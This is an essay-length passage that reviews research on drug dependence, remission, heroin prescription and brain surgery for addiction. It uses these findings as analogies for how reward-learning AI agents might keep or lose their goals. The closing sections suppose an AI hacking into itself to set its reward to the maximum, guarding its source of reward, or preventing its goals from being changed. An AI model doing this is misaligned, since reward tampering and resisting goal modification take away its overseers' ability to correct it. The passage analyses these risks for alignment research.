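Rates of dependence don't follow the intensity of the pleasure a drug gives. Nicotine is a mild drug, yet two-thirds of its users become dependent, compared with about a fifth of cocaine users. Smokers rarely have to give up a job or a marriage in order to smoke, so they have little reason to stop before becoming dependent. The drug with the highest rate of dependence thus probably displaces the fewest other goals. Measured rates also depend on whom researchers survey and when. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* cites an earlier survey of people aged 15 to 54, in which only about 32% of tobacco users and 15% of alcohol users had become dependent, perhaps partly because many of them were still young.

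About four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. Some of them tried it only once and didn't know where to get more, so they shouldn't all be counted as people whose goals withstood the drug. A fairer test would include only people who had felt the drug's full effect several times and could easily have gotten more.

### Heroin and prescribed painkillers

Robinson and Berridge write that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, but under 4% of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use. The difference is striking because heroin and prescription opioids act on the same receptors. The heroin figure is reasonably well supported, but the figure for pain patients is probably too low for those who take opioids long-term.

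In a two-page letter, *Risk of heroin dependence in newly incident heroin users*, Santiago Rivera, Havens and colleagues (2018) estimated that 23 to 38% of new heroin users were dependent within a year of starting. They found more than 1,000 new users in national surveys from 2002 to 2016 (MSUToday, *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent*, 2018). They looked only at the first year because fewer users would have died or gone to prison by then. The rate varied a lot, reaching nearly 50 to 60% in some recent years.

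In three earlier surveys of people who had ever used heroin, the pooled rate of dependence was 26%, according to Drug Policy Facts. Oddly, this lifetime rate is no higher than the first-year rate. Heroin may have become riskier, or the earlier surveys may have missed the users who fared worst. The rate depends even more on the definition used. In the 2001–02 survey, 28% of heroin users had been dependent, but Reason's *Heroin Users Are Less Likely to Be Dependent* reports that 63% of them had experienced some heroin disorder, a category that also includes "abuse".

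Robinson and Berridge cite *Science-Based Actions Can Help Address the Opioid Crisis*, a commentary by Epstein, Heilig and Shaham (2018) that describes addicted pain patients as a small proportion but a large number. *What percentage of chronic nonmalignant pain patients* (2008), a review that combined 24 studies with 2,507 patients, also reported a small proportion, 3.27%. But in another group of studies in that review, urine tests showed that a fifth of patients either had taken an opioid that nobody had prescribed or lacked the one they were supposed to be taking.

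Later estimates are higher. *Prevalence of problematic pharmaceutical opioid use in patients with chronic non-cancer pain* (2024) combined 148 studies and found dependence or opioid use disorder in 9.3% of patients, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 14.8%. The US government page *Opioid Overdose Crisis* gives 8 to 12%. Individual studies vary widely, and *Chronic pain and opioid misuse* cites one review in which prevalence ranged from zero to 31%. About one in ten seems a fair estimate for people with chronic pain. The rate could still be under 4% among everyone prescribed opioids, because many take them for only a few days.

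Even a rate of one in ten among pain patients is well below the rate for heroin users. This may be because pain patients mostly swallow their opioids, which then take effect more slowly than if injected or smoked. It may also be because pain patients did not seek out a drug, while people who try heroin are an unusual group before they start. No study has separated these explanations by giving heroin to a random sample of the public.

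### How many people stop

In 1962 Charles Winick noticed that people disappeared from the US government's list of narcotic addicts as they got older. By the age of 37, 73% of those once listed as heroin addicts were no longer on it. Winick assumed, wrongly, that the list was complete and that everyone who had left it had stopped using heroin. But as Heyman recounts, later surveys of the general population support Winick's basic idea that many people grow out of addiction, often without treatment.

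Respondents to these surveys report whether they have ever been dependent on a drug and whether they have been in the past year. If 4% of a population have ever been dependent and 1% still are, then (4 − 1)/4, or 75%, of those who were ever dependent have remitted. Some of that 75% may relapse next year, and some still use the drug in moderation.

Heyman found that half of the people who become dependent on cocaine remit within about four years, whereas for alcohol it takes about 16 years. The yearly remission rate stays roughly the same however long people have been dependent, so about 16% of those still dependent on cocaine remit each year, compared with about 4% for alcohol. At that rate, 18% of people who become dependent on cocaine would still be dependent after ten years. About a fifth of people who try cocaine become dependent, so fewer than 4% of those who try it would be dependent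 for ten years or more.

Dependent cocaine users stop at a roughly constant rate however long they have been using, which is evidence that cocaine rarely takes over someone's goals for good. If each year of use replaced more of a person's earlier goals, those who had used cocaine for many years should be less likely to stop than those who had used it for two. The rate should also fall because the people who find it easiest to stop leave the group first. But people in their thirties often have children or careers that give them new reasons to stop, which may offset any loss of their earlier goals. About 5% of dependent cocaine users were still using heavily well into their forties.

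Patients in treatment do worse. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* reports that in 1943, six months after leaving a federal hospital for addiction, only 13% of voluntary patients were abstinent, compared with 27% of those on probation and 31% of those on parole. In *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment*, abstinence after six to twelve months generally ranged from 18 to 50% across studies of opioid users. Results look better over decades. Among the Australians with heroin dependence followed in *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% at the start to 24.4% after 18 to 20 years. Almost all of that drop came in the first 11 years.

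Addiction can have both a high relapse rate and a high remission rate. Suppose a man tries to stop once a year and has a one in six chance of lasting success each time. A clinic that follows him for six months after one attempt will probably record a relapse, but he has a 52% chance of stopping for good within four years.

### Soldiers who left their heroin behind

American soldiers in Vietnam could buy cheap, very pure heroin, and the government feared that they would bring their addictions home. In a study described in *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, the sociologist Lee Robins found that 45% of returning soldiers had used opium or heroin in Vietnam. Her team interviewed nearly 900 men who had come home in September 1971, about half of them chosen because they had tested positive for drugs on departure. In the general sample, around 20% said they had been addicted in Vietnam. Only about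 5% of the men who had been addicted became addicted again within ten months of their return, and 12% within three years.

About half of the veterans who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin again at home. Even among veterans who used it more than once a week for a long time, only about half became addicted again. These men knew how heroin felt and had found a supplier, so they are much better evidence of goal preservation than someone who tried cocaine once.

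Some critics replied that the veterans "were never really addicted". Heyman objects that if recovery proves that someone was never an addict, no evidence could show that addicts recover. The critics would have a better case if they had identified the false addicts before the men went home.

We can't tell from the study why the men stopped, because so much changed at once. They left the war and the places where they had used heroin, and returned to families and jobs in a country where the drug was expensive and weak. The army also tested their urine before departure and held back those who failed, which gave them a strong reason to stop for at least a few days. *Military veterans with mental health problems* notes that those who continued to use opiates at home tended to have used drugs before they enlisted. A bored soldier far from home also has few goals for heroin to displace. Back home,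 the men again had goals that competed with the drug, and most of them stopped using it.

### Offering something else

Experimenters can vary the alternative while keeping the drug the same. At Columbia University, the psychologist Carl Hart recruited regular crack cocaine users who weren't seeking treatment and had them live on a hospital ward. They sampled a dose in the morning and later chose several times between another dose and $5 in cash or a voucher. They usually chose the cocaine when the dose was large, but often took the $5 when it was small. Hart has said that when he raised the offer to $20, every user of crack or methamphetamine took the money.

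So users would give up a dose for enough money, and the amount needed depended on the size of the dose. But a user who takes $20 may be planning to spend it on cocaine next week, which would show patience rather than other goals. Choosing between one dose and cash on a quiet ward is also very different from spending an evening at home with a dealer's number.

Trials that pay people for abstinence last longer and take place in ordinary life. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues at the University of Vermont gave counselling to 40 people with cocaine dependence. For cocaine-free urine samples, half also earned vouchers they could exchange for goods but not cash. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others, and the longest period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks instead of 6. Modest payments wouldn't have this effect if users were unable to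 respond to reasons. But even with vouchers, the longest period without cocaine averaged slightly less than half of the trial.

Rats also often choose other rewards over drugs. In the best-known of Serge Ahmed's experiments, 94% of the rats chose saccharin over cocaine. Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats with a history of taking methamphetamine or heroin almost always chose brief contact with another rat over the drug, but went back to the drug if the researchers delayed the contact or punished it with shocks.

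Vincent Pascoli and colleagues in Geneva found an exception in mice that pressed a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with light. When the researchers began punishing some presses with a foot shock, about 40% of the mice stopped and 60% went on. In comparable tests with cocaine, only about a fifth of rodents persist. Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons may therefore displace an animal's other interests more often than drugs do, which is a reason not to assume that drug rates apply to electrodes. However, Pascoli's mice could only press the lever or do nothing, so they had little reason to stop except the pain. The rats in the other experiments could choose sweet water or company instead.

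### When the supply is secure

When a person spends all day raising money for heroin, it isn't clear whether the drug changed what he values or whether he is just short of money. To find out, one could guarantee his supply and see what he does with his time. Clinics that prescribe heroin have come close to running this experiment.

In the mid-1990s, Ambros Uchtenhagen led Swiss trials that gave injectable heroin to more than 1,000 people whose earlier treatment had failed. Patients injected under supervision at a clinic several times a day. Their doses rose at first, then levelled off at an average of roughly half a gram a day, although patients could ask for more. Among those who stayed for 18 months, the share with permanent jobs rose from 14% to 32%, and the share with income from illegal activities fell from 69% to 10%.

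These patients don't look like idle wireheads or like agents that guard their supply without limit. Much of their earlier crime was apparently a way to get heroin, and most of it ended when they no longer had to commit crimes for the drug. They returned to their other goals more slowly, and two-thirds still had no permanent job. But long illness, a criminal record and several clinic visits a day would all make a job hard to find, so their unemployment doesn't show that they had lost interest in work. The patients who stayed in treatment may also have been the ones who were doing well.

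The Swiss trials had no control group, but later trials did. In one, John Strang and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 127 long-term heroin users in England to injectable heroin, injectable methadone or oral methadone. Methadone is a slower-acting opioid that prevents withdrawal without much of a high. After about six months, 66% of the heroin group had largely given up street heroin, compared with 19% of those on oral methadone.

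Still, many people do well on the duller substitute, which would be surprising if they wanted only the strongest available reward. *Opioid relapse and its predictors among methadone maintenance patients* (Nguyen and Dinh, 2023) used urine tests and found that 13.1% of 655 Vietnamese patients had relapsed during treatment, and that relapse was more likely in those who had used drugs for longer. *Characteristics and comorbidities of patients on opioid agonist therapy in Switzerland* found that heroin use among patients on prescribed opioids fell from 41.3% in 2014–2016 to 25.0% in 2022–2024. Their cocaine use also fell, from 40.0% to 31.0%, although they were not prescribed cocaine.

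Employment can also rise as heroin use falls. *Evaluation of a community-based integrated heroin addiction treatment model in Chinese patients* followed 210 people for two years. The share who tested positive for morphine fell from 61% to 30%, while employment rose from 24% to 51% and the crime rate fell from 32% to under 2%. The study had no comparison group, and supervised patients may underreport crime.

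Hospital patients who control their own opioid pump after surgery show how people with no history of addiction use a drug when their access to it is secure. Pressing a button delivers a small dose of morphine, and the pump then gives no more for several minutes. A common setting is 1 mg with a six-minute wait, which allows up to 240 mg a day. Patients typically take far less than that, and they press less often as the wound heals. Many accept some pain because more morphine makes them sick or drowsy.

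This levelling off is reassuring but easy to explain. The small doses arrive slowly and produce little euphoria, and the patient has the pump for only a few days. The woman with the dial was also being treated for pain, but her device produced erotic sensations and she had it for years.

### Compulsion or choice

Theorists who treat addiction as a choice can point to the veterans, Hart's volunteers and the many people who quit on their own in their thirties. People who respond to vouchers, or who stop using heroin when they fly home, are weighing the drug against alternatives. On this view, a drug displaces someone's other goals when it is the best option available, and the remedy is to offer a better one.

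Robinson and Berridge accept most of these facts. They agree that addiction is not compulsive in Aristotle's sense, as when the wind carries a man off and he contributes nothing himself. In their view, an urge "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They compare it to starvation, in which people dream about food and find it almost irresistible but can still refuse a meal for a good enough reason. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, constantly crave food even when they are obese, so a change in the brain can produce this kind of craving without a shortage of food.

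Robinson and Berridge's best evidence is that people are more likely to use drugs after cravings and reminders of the drug. A passing reminder should matter little if people took drugs only because they judged them worth it, since use would then follow changes in price and circumstances. A recent meta-analysis they cite found that a one-unit rise in measures of craving and exposure to cues more than doubled the odds of later use and relapse. In another study, heroin users whose attention was drawn more strongly to heroin-related cues were more likely to relapse within three months. Some crack users search the ground for pebbles that look like pieces of the drug, which is hard to explain as a considered choice because the pebbles are worthless and the users presumably know it.

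A choice theorist could answer that cravings are just desires, and that everyone acts on desires that come and go. The disagreement is then about whether these desires are faulty. People's own judgment of their desires helps answer that question, as it did with the woman who begged others to limit her stimulator. If someone vows every morning to stop using heroin and uses it every evening, calling this a "choice" does little to describe the conflict.

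Robinson and Berridge's explanation of why some people stop is less satisfactory. They suggest that many of these people never became strongly sensitised, which is close to the claim that Vietnam veterans were never really addicted. The explanation could still be right, and it has an advantage over the critics' version because researchers can measure responses to drug cues before anyone tries to stop. Some studies have found that stronger brain responses to cues predict relapse. If people with very strong responses stopped at the usual rate once they had a good job or a new baby, the case for compulsion would be much weaker.

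The evidence best fits a middle position, in which most users can weigh the drug against other things and a good alternative changes what they do. In a minority, the drug also strengthens the urge to take it, so they need a much better alternative and have to resist more often. For the theorists' question, this means an agent's behaviour under a strong reward depends on what else is available as well as on how much it values reward.

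### What makes displacement more likely

The availability of alternatives is the factor with the strongest experimental support. Hart could change a user's choice by changing the amount of money offered instead of the drug, and Higgins did the same over months with vouchers. In the residential treatment studies, weak social support after discharge was associated with relapse. In one mixed group of alcohol and heroin patients, structured aftercare extended the median time before relapse from 75 to 209 days. People without work or friends also tend to have other problems, so the correlations exaggerate how much a job or a friend would help.

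Hart's volunteers showed that a larger dose makes the drug harder to refuse. *Predictors of Relapse after Inpatient Opioid Detoxification during 1-Year Follow-Up* reports that, among 466 men, those who relapsed had used larger amounts, for longer, and had injected more often than those who did not. But heavy use is partly a symptom of addiction, so this doesn't prove that the dose caused the relapse.

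The effect of delivery speed is also hard to separate from differences between users. In a study funded by NIDA, the US drug abuse research institute, 7.5% of young people who were misusing prescription opioids began to use heroin within three years, and sniffing or snorting the pills was among the strongest predictors. But someone who crushes a pill to snort it may already want the high more than someone who swallows it. Animal experiments can separate the effect of delivery from that prior desire. Robinson and Berridge report that rats with intermittent access to cocaine, which produces repeated sharp peaks in the brain, develop stronger motivation for the drug than rats with continuous access for six hours or more, so at least in rats, the spikes matter more than the total amount.

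Some people are much more vulnerable to addiction than others. In the 2008 review of pain patients, the rate of abuse or addiction was 0.19% in studies that excluded people with a history of either, about a seventeenth of the overall rate. Lopez-Quintero's study found a higher risk in people with psychiatric disorders or another dependence. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain* cites a study in which people who started cannabis as teenagers had 3.9 to 7.2 times the odds of a cannabis disorder compared with those who started as adults. Turner's account would predict this, because teenagers have had less time to acquire goals that compete with a drug, but their brains may also be more sensitive to it.

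## People who have their reward circuits altered to keep an earlier goal

Some people who keep returning to a drug ask doctors to change the part of the brain that makes them want it. They do this for a goal they already had, such as saving their marriage or staying alive. They are the nearest human case to an agent that modifies its own reward to preserve its goals, although a surgeon or a medication makes the change.

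### Wanting to stop wanting

In a 1971 essay on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stop. The willing addict craves it just as much, approves of the craving, and would try to restore it if it weakened. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has cravings but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

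Only the unwilling addict has a good reason to accept a treatment that removes the craving. The willing addict would refuse it, much as Omohundro's book-loving agent would resist anyone who tried to make it burn books. He too would be preserving his goals, but one of them came from the drug. An agent that reasons from its current goals protects whatever goals it has at the time, so this reasoning can't protect a goal it has already lost.

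The same person may be an unwilling addict on Monday morning and a willing one on Friday night, and can plan on Monday to stop themselves from using on Friday. This is called precommitment. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

An agent that discounts the future by a constant factor γ, as in the earlier examples, does not need such plans. When two rewards both come a day closer, their values grow by the same proportion, so the agent's preference between them does not change. Psychologists often model human impatience with a hyperbolic formula instead, in which a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + D). Suppose a woman can take heroin on Friday, a reward of size 10, or stay clean and see her daughter five days later, a reward of size 30. On Monday the heroin is worth 10/5 = 2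 and the visit 30/10 = 3, so she plans to stay clean. By Friday the heroin is worth 10 and the visit 30/6 = 5, so she takes the heroin.

On Monday she should accept a treatment that would cut the heroin's value below 5. But if she can cancel the treatment on Friday and it stops working immediately, she will. If it takes three days to wear off, the prospect of full-strength heroin is worth only 10/4 = 2.5 on Friday, so she does not cancel. How long a treatment takes to undo can therefore matter as much as how strongly it acts. The woman with the dial, who asked others to limit her access, could undo her plan just by asking them again.

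### Drugs that weaken the reward

Naltrexone occupies opioid receptors without activating them, so heroin has little effect on someone who is taking it. *Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders* notes that naltrexone doesn't appear to reduce craving directly, and that patients must stop using opioids before they start taking it. Patients are also less likely to keep taking naltrexone than methadone or buprenorphine, which activate the receptors. They stay in treatment longest on methadone, which activates the receptors fully.

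In a Russian trial that Evgeny Krupitsky and colleagues published in 2012, naltrexone worked much better as an implant than as tablets, which patients had to choose to take every day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people who had just come off opioids to a naltrexone implant that lasted about two months, daily naltrexone tablets, or placebos. After six months, 53% of the implant group were still in treatment and had not relapsed, compared with 16% of the tablet group and 11% of the placebo group.

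All these people had agreed to a treatment that would block heroin's effects, so at the start they at least said they wanted to stop using it. Most of those on tablets did not stick to that goal for six months. Some may have quit treatment because of side effects or a long journey to the clinic, but those reasons don't easily explain why the implant did so much better.

Doctors prescribe GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide for diabetes and obesity, and some patients say they also lose interest in alcohol. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a nine-week trial in 48 people with alcohol use disorder. Compared with the placebo group, those who had weekly semaglutide injections drank less in a laboratory session and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days. The trial is evidence that the drug can weaken a desire, but not that people will use it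 to protect an earlier goal, because the participants weren't seeking treatment for their drinking. Semaglutide takes weeks to leave the body, so it should be harder to abandon on impulse than a daily tablet.

### Electrodes for men who could not stop drinking

Bach, Luderer and colleagues (2023), in *Deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens in treatment-resistant alcohol use disorder*, tested DBS in 12 men in Germany who had been dependent on alcohol for at least ten years and for whom long rehabilitation and drug treatment had not worked. The men had averaged about 17 drinks a day. Surgeons put electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of all 12, but only half received current for the first six months. Neither the men nor the clinicians who assessed them knew who was receiving it.

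| First six months | Current on (6 men) | Current off (6 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Men who drank at all | 5 | 6 |
| Average days to first drink | 70.5 | 29.7 |
| Days without alcohol | 80% | 50% |
| Days of heavy drinking | 23% | 47% |

The trial did not show a benefit on its main outcome, the time to the first drink. If stimulation did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 62% of the time. The results are compatible with stimulation cutting the risk of drinking by 80% or raising it by a factor of 2.6. Bach and colleagues had wanted 30 patients but had only 12, so they were unlikely to detect a moderate benefit.

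Days without alcohol, heavy drinking, craving and the ability to enjoy things did all favour stimulation. But Bach and colleagues compared the groups on about fifteen measures at the six-month visit. Four showed a clear difference, and chance alone would produce about one. The share of days without alcohol also rose among the men without current, from 22% before surgery to 50%, compared with a rise from 33% to 80% among the stimulated men. Hope, close attention from doctors and slight damage from inserting the electrodes could all have contributed.

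*Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a treatment shouldn't be judged by whether a patient takes a first drink, because short lapses are common and patients also value drinking less. This is reasonable, and a man who goes from drinking on most days to drinking on one day in five has recovered much of his earlier life. Evidence of this kind of benefit would be more convincing if a new trial chose a reduction in heavy drinking days as its main outcome in advance. The paper also describes an experiment in which accumbens stimulation made alcohol-dependent rats drink more after a period without alcohol, so a benefit can't be taken for granted.

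All 12 men accepted brain surgery to stop drinking, but 11 of them drank within six months. Their earlier goal was not enough to keep most of them abstinent, and losing the craving may not be enough either. In an earlier German series, all five patients said they no longer craved alcohol, but only two stayed abstinent for years. The other three drank less than before.

### Electrodes and ultrasound for heroin addiction

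*Long-term results after deep brain stimulation of nucleus accumbens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes eight people with heroin addiction who received stimulation of both the accumbens and the neighbouring internal capsule. Five stayed abstinent for more than three years, two relapsed, and the researchers lost contact with one. Average craving fell from 7.6 out of 10 to 0.8 after two years, but this average excludes the patients who relapsed. With only eight patients, the true rate of lasting abstinence could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

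*Effects of deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in a larger group, with 12 of 20 patients staying off heroin for five years. The two studies share several researchers, so some patients may appear in both, and neither study had a control group. *Invasive and Non-Invasive Neuromodulation for the Treatment of Substance Use Disorders* cites less encouraging results from a review of 21 patients addicted to various drugs, 52% of whom relapsed, though often less severely than before.

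Individual cases show why a control group matters. One heroin user stayed abstinent, apart from a single lapse, for nine months while his stimulator was off without his knowledge. Another stayed off heroin for three and a half years after his stimulation ended. Stimulation may have given the second man time to build a life without heroin, but it can't explain the first man's nine months. In a third patient, stimulation through one set of contacts cut daily heroin use from 0.5 grams to 0.1, while stimulation through other contacts on the same electrodes made his craving and use worse. Moving the stimulation by a few millimetres can evidently change whether it supports the earlier goal or increases drug use.

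Stimulation also doesn't block a drug's effects as naltrexone does, so a patient can relapse while the device is on. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders* describes a 39-year-old man who improved at first, relapsed several times even though his doctors kept adjusting the settings, and died of a heroin overdose. In an American trial of four patients, two remained abstinent and a third used drugs less. Doctors removed the fourth patient's device because he didn't comply with the study's requirements.

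Low-intensity focused ultrasound can reach the accumbens through the skull without an implant and without destroying tissue. In the first trial for opioid addiction, two people received a lower dose and two a higher one. Only the two on the higher dose had less craving 90 days later, but all four had negative urine tests for opioids throughout. Something other than reduced craving must have kept at least two of them abstinent, perhaps the support and testing that came with the trial. In a second trial, five of eight people were abstinent after 90 days and the other three used drugs less often. Neither trial had a sham group, and 90 days is short for an illness in which people often relapse later.

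High-intensity ultrasound is a different treatment that kills tissue by heating it. By mid-2026, doctors had reported one person with severe alcohol addiction who stayed abstinent for a year after they used it to destroy part of the accumbens on both sides of the brain. Surgeons in China had already tried destroying the accumbens with heated electrodes in many more patients.

### Destroying the accumbens

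Surgically destroying part of the reward circuit is the extreme form of precommitment, since the person can never undo it. *Neurosurgical treatment for addiction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a hospital in Xi'an began using this surgery to treat addiction in 2000. Of its first 28 patients, 58% of those followed for more than six months relapsed. Private hospitals nevertheless advertised the surgery, and at least 1,000 people had had it by the end of 2004. China's Ministry of Health stopped hospitals from offering it as a routine service in November 2004.

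The best long-term record is *Long-Term Changes in the Personality and Psychopathological Profile of Opiate Addicts* (Ge, Chang and colleagues, 2013), which followed 60 consecutive patients for five years. Of the 57 whose outcome could be judged, 27 (47%) never used opiates again. Lasting side effects occurred in 29 patients. Twelve had trouble remembering new events, ten acted with purpose less often or responded less to their surroundings, and eleven had a weaker sense of smell. Most of these problems faded within two years, but two people had weakened motivation for three years or more.

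| Five years after surgery | Lasting side effects | No lasting side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed off opiates | 15 | 12 |
| Relapsed or counted as a failure | 14 | 16 |

The operation removed the one desire and left the rest of the person alone in at most 12 of 57 people (21%). Surgeons couldn't easily improve on this by adjusting the size of the lesion. Lesions averaged 220 cubic millimetres on each side in patients who stayed abstinent and 185 in those who didn't, but patients with side effects also had larger lesions, and those who lost motivation averaged 244. The tissue that supports craving for heroin apparently overlaps with tissue that supports wanting in general.

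Better placement of the lesion may have offered more room for improvement. One trial randomly assigned 78 patients to four ways of making the lesion. After four years, about three-quarters of the patients treated with the two better methods were abstinent, compared with about 30% of those treated with the other two.

*The Perils of Ablative Stereotactic Radiosurgery for the Nucleus Accumbens* (Sun, Nuttin and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more negative account of the Chinese operations, describing catastrophic personality changes, emotional flattening and profound loss of motivation. It warns that damage to the accumbens could leave a patient an "emotionally flat automaton", but does not report how often this happened. John Adler co-authored both this editorial and the five-year study. Both accounts could be accurate, because the team that introduced the operation treated the study's patients,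 while some private hospitals lacked the necessary expertise. The study also relied on patients to report their own side effects, and someone who has lost interest in most things may not report it.

### What happened to other desires

The results for stimulation were more hopeful in the alcohol trial. On a questionnaire about everyday pleasures, where a higher score means less enjoyment, the stimulated men's score fell from 3.8 to 0.8 in six months. The unstimulated men's score rose from 3.0 to 6.2, so about half of the final gap arose because they got worse. Stimulation strong enough to be worth testing as a treatment for drinking didn't dull the men's enjoyment of other things or make them manic.

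The stimulation may not have affected the men's smoking. Their average nicotine dependence score was 6.8 both before surgery and six months later. Yet of ten smokers who had accumbens stimulation for other illnesses, three had quit two and a half years later without being treated for smoking. These groups are too small to show whether stimulation affects one craving or several.

Other effects clearly went beyond the addiction. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, found that a man receiving stimulation for alcohol addiction bet more carefully in a gambling task when the stimulation was on. A patient treated for cocaine addiction temporarily had a lower sex drive. Among 18 people who had recovered from heroin addiction after accumbens lesions, sex drive and appetite increased, possibly because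 they had given up heroin, which suppresses both. But two of the 57 patients in the five-year study lost interest in sex.

Removing a desire also leaves people with time to fill. *Efficacy of Invasive and Non-Invasive Brain Modulation Interventions for Addiction* describes two patients who stopped using heroin after DBS but still occasionally took other drugs, including amphetamine and alcohol. They said they had no craving and blamed boredom and trouble coping with work. If they were right, the stimulation had removed the craving, but the lives they had hoped to return to didn't yet keep them occupied.

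Patients who stayed off opiates in the five-year lesion study rated their health, relationships and surroundings much higher than before the operation, and the number with jobs rose from 11 to 15 of 27. People who relapsed reported no clear improvement in any of these areas. Abstinence probably caused much of the difference, though people whose lives were going well for other reasons would also have found it easier to abstain.

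### Pressure from families, courts and clinics

A patient who consents to treatment may be protecting somebody else's goal. Levin-Carrion and colleagues point out that many people with severe addictions face legal, financial and family pressure. A man who tells a surgeon that he hates his habit may mean it, or he may be saying it to satisfy his wife. If he would happily go on using heroin without pressure from her, he is Frankfurt's willing addict, and his operation is a case of other people modifying an agent against its present goals.

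Marriage shows how hard it is to separate a patient's own goals from outside pressure. Of the 27 people who stayed off opiates in the five-year lesion study, 23 were married before surgery, compared with 14 of the 30 who didn't. A wife gives a man his own reason to stay clean, but she may also have insisted on the operation. If he agrees because he would hate to lose her, the pressure works through a goal he already has, so the case still counts as goal preservation. By contrast, a man who chooses surgery over prison may care only about avoiding prison, in which case he has no reason to stay clean once the threat has passed.

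One could test whether patients want the treatment themselves by watching what they do when outside pressure ends. A man who continues his naltrexone injections after his probation ends probably wants them. This test can't be used on patients treated with lesions, because they can't undo the treatment however much they resent it.

Patients at the Chinese clinics faced another kind of pressure. Ma and colleagues describe private hospitals that promoted the operation for profit, and local ethics committees that were sometimes "just a formality". Every other treatment had failed these patients, and they paid for an experimental one after being led to think it was easy and effective. Many of them may well have been unwilling addicts, but a person who doesn't know that surgery could weaken her motivation hasn't agreed to that risk for the sake of her earlier goals.

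The objection is weaker against the German alcohol trial. All 12 men consented in writing to a trial in which any of them might spend six months with their electrodes switched off. Many other patients declined to take part because they didn't want brain surgery, which suggests that people at those hospitals felt free to refuse.

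## How a patient's reward system differs from an artificial agent's

Every patient so far had a human brain, a body that gets tired and usually a doctor, and an artificial agent may have none of these. The clinical results apply to artificial agents only to the extent that they come from reward learning in general, rather than from being an ill person with an implanted electrode. Some of the differences make a collapse into idleness more likely in a machine than in a patient, and others make it less likely.

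### Whether people are evidence about machines at all

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers pay too little attention to people. People come to care about things in the world, such as dogs or even diamonds, so some mechanism in the brain must produce this caring, and researchers could in principle discover it. There is no such guarantee for an idealised agent that exists only on paper. Turner and Pope wanted to understand the mechanism without assuming that whatever happens in people will probably happen in AI. By that standard, it would be a mistake to expect 17% of artificial agents to pick up harmful new pursuits because 17% of patients on dopamine agonists did, but an explanation of why the drug changed what those patients wanted might also apply to artificial agents.

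Pope thinks people and current AI systems learn in much the same way. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he said brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what they will sense or read next, with a little additional learning from reward. Steven Byrnes disagrees about language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, that nothing in biology learns like this, and that nobody can extrapolate from them to brain-like AI or other reinforcement-learning agents. If he is right, studies of patients are good evidence about brain-like AI, which nobody has built yet, but poor evidence about language models.

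A critic of Turner and Pope suggested that human values may look stable only because people have so little ability to modify themselves. If people could do so freely, the stable parts might change too. Patients with electrodes can modify themselves a little more than most people can, but their tools are poor.

### Crude current and exact edits

An electrode sends current into whatever tissue is near it. *Programming for Stimulation-Induced Transient Nonmotor Psychiatric Symptoms* describes Parkinson's patients with electrodes in or near the subthalamic nucleus. Stimulation made one patient inexplicably euphoric and another hypomanic. A third hallucinated, and two wailed. Clinicians lowered the euphoric patient's voltage from 2.5 to 1.9 volts. For one of the patients who wailed, they kept the voltage about the same and changed which contacts the current flowed between. Ramasubbu and colleagues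 point out that clinicians treating depression often have no immediate reaction to guide them, so their first choice of contact may be wrong.

Software can be changed much more precisely than a brain. Byrnes notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that an AI might hack into itself and adjust its own learning rates, whereas a person would need brain surgery to do something similar. An agent with this access could get more of whatever it already wanted. A reward-maximising agent could set its reward to the maximum without the convulsions or numbness that some patients suffered, which makes it more likely to become idle or spend its lifetime guarding its source of reward. A current-goal agent could prevent its goals from changing.

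People can already edit their reward functions, in a rough way, to agree with the values they have learned. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Most of us would applaud, but Byrnes asks us to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function and finding that the agent had rewritten it.

An agent that can rewrite its reward rule exactly should also be less likely to redirect its motivation by accident than the Parkinson's patients who became gamblers without choosing to. But it may not be able to foresee what it will learn from the new rule, because its learned values are spread through a large network. Byrnes compares some of what such a network contains to the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming, which even a careful observer would struggle to describe. An agent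 that edited its reward without understanding what its network had learned could end up with goals it never intended, much as the patients did.

### Tolerance, batteries and doctors

A patient's reward often fades, whereas an agent whose reward is a number in memory need never develop tolerance. The elated phases that de Haan and colleagues heard about lasted roughly two days. Suppose a switch gives a reward of 10 on first use and a fifth less with each further use, while work always gives 1. A reward-maximising agent would use the switch eleven times and then go back to work. An observer might think it had kept its goals, when it went back only because the switch now gave less reward than work. Some patients who seem to show goal preservation may also have stopped only because the reward faded.

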